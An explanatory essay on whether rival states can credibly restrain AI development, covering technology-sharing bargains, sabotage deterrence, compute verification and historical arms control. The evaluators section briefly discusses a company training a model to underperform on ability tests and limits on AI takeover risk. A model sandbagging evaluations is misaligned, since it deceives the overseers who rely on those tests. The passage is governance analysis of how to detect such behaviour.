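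In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. A state that pays for research may make a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both. Each discovery is useful immediately, and any of them could be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which benefits the winner and hurts the loser from then on. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so a lead of two discoveries stays at two. If the leader doesn't share, or the laggard does any research, the bargain ends permanently and both states do what they would have done without it, which is usually to race.

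The leader gains a guaranteed victory. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Stafford and Trager find that the gap sometimes has to be neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

| Size of the gap | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 discovery** | Refuses, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Accepts | Race |
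| **2 discoveries** | Accepts | Accepts | Bargain |
| **3 or more** | Accepts | Refuses, because it would probably win anyway | Race |

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. In this example, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the reduction were only 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would have so little to fear from a race that it would never share.

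The effect of the gap between leader and laggard depends on how valuable everyday AI discoveries are and how damaging accidents are. If everyday discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal. If accidents are very damaging, a leader may keep sharing with even a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. If everyday discoveries are valuable enough, the two race whatever the size of the gap.

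Plain payments can still work, especially if discoveries are rare and the leader extends its lead slowly. Sharing technology works better when discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is probably far off. The bargain can survive some cheating. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still decide that the research isn't worth the expense and the risk of accidents. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over on a fixed schedule. That deal may collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing new from one that is cheating.

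Stafford and Trager's main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many countries objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return. The superpowers then added commitments to share civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager think the superpowers made this offer because several countries were close to building a bomb, and that most of the other countries accepted it because they were not close. The evidence on whether the exchange reduced proliferation is mixed. Studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor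 that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

AI would be a harder case. A country can run a power station without coming very close to a bomb, but in the model each shared AI discovery is a step toward the breakthrough that the laggard has promised not to pursue. The bargain also ends when the leader wins, because the leader keeps the final discovery and the laggard has no assurance about how it will be treated afterwards. Technology sharing can therefore make promises credible during a race, but not a promise to share the final prize.

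### Threats of sabotage

A state could also stop its rival from becoming strong enough to break its promises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to dominate the others with AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might first secretly disrupt its rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the rival's data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

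The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear superpower would attack because the other could still retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts this logic. Nuclear deterrence lets each side wait safely, but MAIM requires a state to strike before its rival finishes. Tan makes the contrast in numbers. When waiting is safe, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above

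$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi},$$

where $I$ is the cost of the strike, $\pi$ its chance of disarming the enemy and $D$ the damage from nuclear war. If these are 10, 10% and 500, the prize must be worth more than 4,600. A state that expects its rival to finish superintelligence first can't count on waiting being safe, so a terrible outcome does much less to deter it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that each side could therefore be tempted to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other does.

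States would also need to know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single advance is an obvious reason to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state could miss the advance that mattered, or sabotage a rival that was doing nothing unusual. Wildeford and Delaney add that sabotage might fail or provoke a war. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk an American victory in the race rather than carry out its threat of sabotage.

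Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the point at which AI systems conduct AI research without people is a usable red line. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to intervene. They also note that deterrence can work without exact limits, since no state has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They argue that the race to superintelligence would tempt states to pre-empt their rivals anyway, and that clear warnings and gradual escalation would make this temptation less dangerous.

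Hendrycks and Khoja are fairly persuasive about red lines but less so on a different objection, which they attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. The objection is that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and push it toward less risky methods. That could slow a determined state, but stopping it would probably also require a reward for giving up.

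Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became secure against hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like an escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making those projects and the rest of society better able to survive an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over an all-out race.

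Resilience limits the harm a country suffers if it trusts a rival that turns out to be lying, so the country needs less trust to accept the rival's promise. Whether resilience would work against superintelligence depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small, uneven advances, none of which would let one country dominate the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that automated research could produce a leap too large for anyone to withstand.

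### Four questions to ask about a promise

Anyone judging a promise between rivals can ask who would see a breach, how soon, what penalty the violator would face, and who would impose it. The table applies these questions to three promises.

| | A leader will share the prize after winning | A leader will share technology during the race | A company will obey a safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can see a breach?** | The laggard | The laggard, if it can observe the leader's discoveries | A regulator with access to the company |
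| **How soon?** | Immediately | When the next transfer is due | At the next inspection, or when an employee reports it |
| **What does it cost?** | Almost nothing | A renewed race | A fine or a ban |
| **Who imposes the cost?** | Nobody strong enough | The laggard, while it is still close | Courts and regulators, while the law lasts |

A large enough punishment can sometimes make a rival's promise credible even when breaches are hard to detect and punishment is slow. Suppose a breach gains a company 22, half of all breaches go undetected, and punishment comes two years later. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the punishment must exceed about 54 to deter the breach. If every breach were caught and punished immediately, anything above 22 would be enough.

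Even the threat of a large punishment does not make a promise credible if nobody will carry it out. A government may threaten to resume racing if its rival cheats, then decide that a race would be too dangerous. A regulator may be unwilling to shut down a company on which much of the economy depends. The party responsible for the punishment needs the power to impose it and a reason to do so after the breach.

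## Can rivals check each other's restraint?

The threat of punishment deters rivals from breaking an agreement only if they expect to be caught. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Rivals could probably verify limits on large AI data centres after a year or two of preparation. Small hidden sites and forbidden research are much harder to detect, and they matter more each year because training a model of a given capability takes fewer chips.

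Verification has to reveal a breach before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. It also has to leave the inspected party safe, because an inspector who can see everything in a rival's laboratory can copy its work or help an air force target it.

Gan's invented payoffs for a pause between two countries show how these aims can conflict. The pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than an open race, and it holds if each side has at least a 32% chance of discovering a breach in time. Suppose each percentage point of that chance exposes secrets, which lowers the inspected country's payoff by 0.03. At 32%, the country loses 0.96 and still prefers the pause. If it loses 0.06 per point instead, it will accept only enough inspection to give its rival a 25% chance of discovery, which is too low to deter cheating.

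### Transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. One of its cases is Iraq, where American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings. A government that expects such treatment has reason to refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons.

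Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states manage to control some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that dual use matters because of its effect on information. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces, a close look exposes more, so agreement is hardest for these technologies.

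Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would avoid both problems, because it could be told apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is less true of today's frontier developers, which use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers. To tell the two activities apart, an inspector may have to look inside the data centre, which would expose much more than counting chips because the data centre holds the company's algorithms and its model weights (the numbers that training produces).

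### Finding the chips

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for them. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A secret factory for the most advanced chips isn't feasible today.

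Existing chips are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments could do better.

Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. The table below gives each site's size in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow at most $10^{24}$ calculations for training one model. The last column shows how long each site would need to perform that many, assuming that each chip performs $5 \times 10^{14}$ calculations a second, about half its maximum.

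| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | A very large industrial site | 6 hours |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 2 days |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 3 weeks |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

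A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample. The sample included only four smaller ones, and the program missed them all. Electricity records have a similar weakness. The world has roughly 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, so if a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would visit 100 to 300 sites by mistake.

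Satellites can already monitor a rival country's AI data centers without its permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because companies' own publications aren't reliable enough on their own. Monitoring by aircraft requires access to the country's airspace, and monitoring electricity use requires help from its power companies. A complete register of chips would require cooperation from manufacturers and governments.

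### Checking what the chips are doing

Scher and colleagues' treaty would start with the United States and China. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. Nobody could keep the computing power of more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the ban. The ban is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as it would allow. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban a thousand times higher.

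Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that operators commit to a record of their computations before inspectors choose which parts to check. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. A cheater who falsified one entry in 10,000 would be much harder to catch, but would have much less computing power to misuse.

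*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which describes the same design, argues that knowing how much computation a training run used, or what share of chips was used for training, reveals little about covert development. Checks on declared work also can't reveal what undeclared chips are doing.

A chip could also use a secret key to sign a statement about its own location or activity, a method called hardware-based attestation. An inspector in another country can then check the statement and learn little else. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the statement, older chips may lack the necessary security, and owners can refuse to install new software. Scher and colleagues consider this technology immature and would begin with inspectors on site. The random-checking design avoids depending on one manufacturer by repeating computations on several different trusted machines.

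Researchers are also testing whether simpler signals could reveal training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Tajdari (2026) tried to detect it from readings that chips already produce, without looking at the model or its data, and tested the method through five rounds of adversarial changes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concluded that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) said in July that the necessary technology could be ready in one to two years. Its author is not a neutral judge, because he contributed to the plan and had recently recommended grants for groups building the technology. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment would cost less than $10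 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

A company can keep its most capable model internal, so outsiders can't test it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could examine that model and see how the company uses it. An evaluator can also check whether the company kept promises unrelated to the amount of computing, such as running the safety tests it described.

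The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies heavily on such evaluators. In one of its proposals, each company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would publish almost all the code and results from the safety share. Evaluators would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, because publishing any capability research done there would help the company's competitors.

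Companies would look for loopholes. They could ask a customer to generate training data with their model and then buy the data, so the proposal bans purchases of AI-generated data. Another version would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help build new ones. Evaluators would have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company might also train a model to do badly on ability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the test tasks and reviewing the company's research records.

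Its most ambitious proposal has evaluators estimate the risk itself. If three companies were each limited to a 1% risk of AI takeover a month, the total chance of a takeover would reach 40% after about 17 months. The AI Futures Project compares this with 75% in an unrestrained race. Such a limit would reward a company for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. However, the estimates would be subjective and easier to dispute than a fixed share of computing power, and companies would press evaluators to make them low.

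The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a simple pause with almost no preparation, but that proposals requiring skilled evaluators would take longer. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026, includes a system of outside auditors.

Companies in one country can accept embedded evaluators much more easily than rival states can. An American company might admit an American auditor who is legally bound to keep its secrets, but a Chinese auditor with the same access could take the company's algorithms back to Beijing.

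Whistleblowers can reveal false records, forbidden research and sites that satellites have missed. If each person on a secret project had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 1,000 people would have a 99% chance of exposure within the year, while one with 50 would have a 22% chance. But employees' decisions are not independent, because a state can choose loyal staff, isolate them and threaten their families. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years. Laws can protect whistleblowers at private companies, but they give little protection to someone exposing a project that the government itself is hiding.

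### How large could a hidden programme be?

Epoch AI counted 4.5 million chips that it didn't trace to a particular company. It attributes about 1.1 million of them to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000.

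A state might hide AI chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could hide them under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It expects that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips by checking sales records and searching for large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, it also estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

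Even that small share of the stock Epoch AI counted would be about 300,000 hidden chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of $10^{27}$ calculations in 11 weeks. A run that size would reach even the looser limits in other proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total. That is right if any project that reaches a certain level endangers everyone, but the share matters more if the main fear is that a hidden project will overtake the open ones. The AI Futures Project's estimate is concerned with this second danger.

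The estimate of more than a decade also assumes that the open projects keep growing and that few of their discoveries leak. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. If a leaked algorithm let the secret project do much more with its chips, the project would need less time.

### Research that needs few chips

Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take only about 41 in five years. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips but probably not one with 41.

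Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies this as a challenge for finding hidden data centres, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that distributed training and better algorithms could make verification much harder.

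Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research as well as large training runs. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest somebody had done forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. Verifying a research ban is probably the least developed part of AI verification, because a few people working out an idea leave little evidence for inspectors to find.

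Inspectors could even make the problem worse, because they can memorize an algorithm and take it home, which they can't do with chips. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader suggested stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that if a laboratory then discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret.

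The scenario tries to avoid this by slowing improvements in algorithms and letting progress come mainly from more chips, which are easier to monitor. Whether that would work depends partly on how researchers find better algorithms. If most discoveries require large experiments, controlling chips also slows research, but if a small group could find a much more efficient method with little computing power, monitoring data centres would not stop them.

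### Does verification have to be complete?

Verification doesn't need to catch every breach if rivals have enough other reasons not to cheat. For example, the technology-sharing bargain that Stafford and Trager model can survive even if the leader can't monitor the laggard's research. A laggard that cheats has to pay for secret research, can't openly use what it discovers, and would be exposed by an accident. If the research had a 10% chance of causing an accident each year, the laggard would have only a 35% chance of keeping it secret for ten years.

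The bargain is most likely to survive hidden research when the final breakthrough is far away or accidents are common or severe. Stafford and Trager suggest that being able to cheat slightly might even help by making a laggard more willing to join, while large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that the leader could probably see. But they test hidden research and hidden discoveries separately, so they haven't shown that a bargain would survive if neither side could monitor the other. Their results also apply only to some combinations of costs and risks, and a laggard that thinks superintelligence is close has a much stronger reason to cheat.

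Some sceptics think that governments would fail to act on what verification revealed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to accuse other countries of violations and keeps observing agreements long after those countries have stopped. Better sensors would not solve that problem. Evidence of a breach is also often ambiguous. For example, a missing shipment of chips could be the start of a secret project or an accounting error. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when inspectors detect a violation, so it doesn't address whether governments would respond.

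Others doubt that negotiations would get far enough for verification to matter. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be willing to make a deal in principle. Political change may sometimes create that willingness. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

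The optimists have the stronger case on large data centres, which are hard to hide and depend on a few suppliers, but the sceptics are more convincing on small sites and algorithms. The sceptics' case also gets stronger as the number of chips needed falls each year. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign their treaty. They propose starting with voluntary transparency and adding restrictions in stages, which would let governments test the inspections before their security depended on them.

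## When have rival states held back a weapon or technology?

Rival states have sometimes held back powerful weapons for decades, but such restraint is rare. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. That is fewer than one a year, even though the count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Coe and Vaynman note that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century, and calculate that the three arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. These figures leave out failed attempts to reach agreement, so they can't be used to work out how often such attempts succeed.

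The United States decided against restraint in one of the five cases below, the hydrogen bomb. In the other four, rivals held back for a time. Three of those periods ended with an open announcement, which better inspections would not have prevented. Only the ban on biological weapons, which is still in force, was secretly violated on a huge scale.

### Battleships, 1922–36

The United States, Britain and Japan came out of the First World War with plans for bigger battle fleets and weak economies to pay for them. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, President Harding meant to talk sweetly to the other naval powers and threaten them with a race if that failed. In February 1922 five countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits:

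| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **British Empire** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France** | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| **Italy** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty defined capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, as warships above 10,000 tons or with guns wider than 8 inches. The three largest navies also scrapped many existing ships, and all five countries agreed to start building almost no new ones for ten years.

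Japanese naval planners feared that 60% of the American tonnage was too little to win a war in the Pacific, and many of them wanted 70%. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limiting the American fleet would make Japan safer, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. He also obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. An American fleet would then have to cross the ocean without strong bases on the way, so Japan could accept fewer ships.

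The treaty had no inspections. Each government reported the size and building dates of its new ships, and its rivals checked these reports through spies and newspapers. Coe and Vaynman think this was enough because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. Lies about a ship's size were harder to catch. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) gives the official displacement of a class of Japanese cruisers as 8,500 tons and estimates the true figure at 14,000. Japan had fitted these ships with heavier guns after the naval treaties lapsed, so cheating explains only part of the gap.

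Competition also moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build, and a conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit on numbers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan almost 70% of the American tonnage in smaller warships but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late, which would leave Japan with 72% of the American tonnage in that class in 1935. The compromise infuriated many Japanese officers. A gunman shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had forced it through, and opponents of the treaties gradually took over the navy.

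In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Naval Treaty. Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the treaty's ratios and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Japan's navy was already working on designs for the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built.

The treaty expired at the end of 1936, almost fifteen years after the five countries signed it. Dingman attributes its end to changes in what each side wanted. The ratios had become a measure of national status, so Japan demanded equality. Governments had come to see warships as a way out of the Depression rather than a waste of money. The Americans and British also expected to win a naval race, and were less afraid of one than they had been in 1921.

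### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then reviewed its whole programme and considered whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super" (Commission memorandum, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). It consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October the committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The weapon would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. No member of the committee was willing to endorse a high-priority programme to build it.

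Six committee members wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that building it would not deter the Soviets from building one too, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore saw little danger in being second. The committee also recommended making more atomic bombs, including some for the battlefield, so the Soviet government might not have found this restraint very reassuring.

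The other two members who signed, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite all countries to join a pledge. They thought it could work without inspectors, because nobody could be sure of a design without testing it and other countries would probably detect the test. A rival could still have prepared everything except the test in secret. American experience suggests that a test would have given more than a year's warning, since the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952 and had bombs that an aircraft could carry in 1954.

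On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build it and decided when his advisers said they could. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

Soviet scientists had started work on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who joined them in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the Soviets would not have matched the restraint the majority proposed, but the majority had argued that the United States would be safe even then. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. The United States never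 offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody knows how the Soviets would have replied.

### Nuclear tests, 1958–63

By the late 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world, which gave governments a reason to stop testing even if they did not trust each other. But the United States feared that the Soviet Union would test secretly underground, and the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would be spies.

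In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year once negotiations began, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested again in the first days of November. Eisenhower (1958) objected in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, but the United States did not restart its own tests, and the Soviet Union then stopped too. If the United States had resumed testing at once, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

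There were no inspectors. Time reported that the American and British halt depended on their own monitoring stations detecting no Soviet explosion. Those stations could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but could easily mistake a small underground one for an earthquake.

The formal promise not to test nuclear weapons lapsed at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any test in advance, and that it would continue its weapons research and laboratory experiments. For the next twenty months each side held back only because it expected the other to. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

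After a moratorium of almost three years, the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have begun preparing these tests well before the announcement. The White House (1961) called the decision a hazard to every human being, and President Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week. The United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, so the Soviet Union's preparations gave it a head start of several months.

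The National Security Archive (2003) describes pressure to test on both sides, so the Soviet Union may simply have been the first to decide to test. Negotiators then spent two years trying to ban all tests. By 1963 the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided this dispute by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but allowing them underground. American military leaders supported the treaty on the condition that the government kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere, which would reduce the head start of a country that left the treaty. The treaty ended most fallout from testing. It is still in force, partly because it did so little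 to hold back the weapons themselves. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

### Biological weapons, from 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His government considered them slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms. It also had reason to fear that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would help poorer countries catch up with the United States.

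The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspections. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

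Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too until he toured American sites in 1991. He had a motive to excuse his own work, but his account fits the security dilemma. The United States had ended its offensive programme but could not prove this to the Soviets without inspections. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that even after the Americans discovered the Soviet programme, they opposed routine inspections, mainly to protect their own defensive research.

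The United States kept its side of the agreement throughout. It did not need biological weapons to deter a biological attack, so even this enormous breach gave it little reason to reconsider.

### Missile defence, 1972–2002

A missile defence can make a rival feel less safe. In the late 1960s each superpower feared that the other might strike first and then shoot down the few missiles that survived to retaliate. Each could respond by building more missiles, but this would cost both sides money without making either safer.

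The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptor missiles per site. A later protocol reduced this to one site each. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union together. Officials who disagreed about what arms control was for could therefore support the same treaty.

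The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance by satellite. Coe and Vaynman compare the agreements of 1972 with a proposed freeze on nuclear forces in 1964, which failed because it would have required inspectors. By the time of the later talks, satellites could monitor well enough without them. A nationwide missile defence also needs huge radars, which take years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. Detection gave the United States time to object, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. It later dismantled the radar.

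The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty remained in force for a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of US withdrawal, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Bush wanted a limited defence against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to it. Eric Edelman, in CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, also points to the long decline in relations between the United States and Russia. By then the United States had much less to fear from a Russian response than it had in 1972.

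### What made restraint last

| | Military value at the time | Could rivals see a breach? | Parties | Cost of being second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | High | Yes, except for small excesses | Five | Moderate, because a rival needed years to build a lead |
| **Hydrogen bomb** | Very high | Probably not before the first test | Two main rivals | Low according to the committee, unacceptable according to Truman |
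| **Nuclear tests** | High | Yes in the atmosphere, often not underground | Three at first, later most countries | Several months of lost testing |
| **Biological weapons** | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | No | Most countries | Low for a nuclear power |
| **Missile defence** | Doubtful | Yes | Two | Low, because more missiles could overwhelm a defence |

How much a state would lose by being second explains more of this pattern than how easily rivals can see a breach. Battleships and missile defences were easy to see, but Japan still left the treaties limiting the first, and the United States the treaty limiting the second, once it wanted to. The United States continued to forgo biological weapons with almost no way to see a breach, because it could tolerate being deceived.

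The number of parties seems to matter less than which countries are left out. The naval treaty worked with five members, while the ABM Treaty had only two and ended because of threats from countries outside it. But with only five cases, any pattern could be a coincidence.

### Did states give up only what they did not need?

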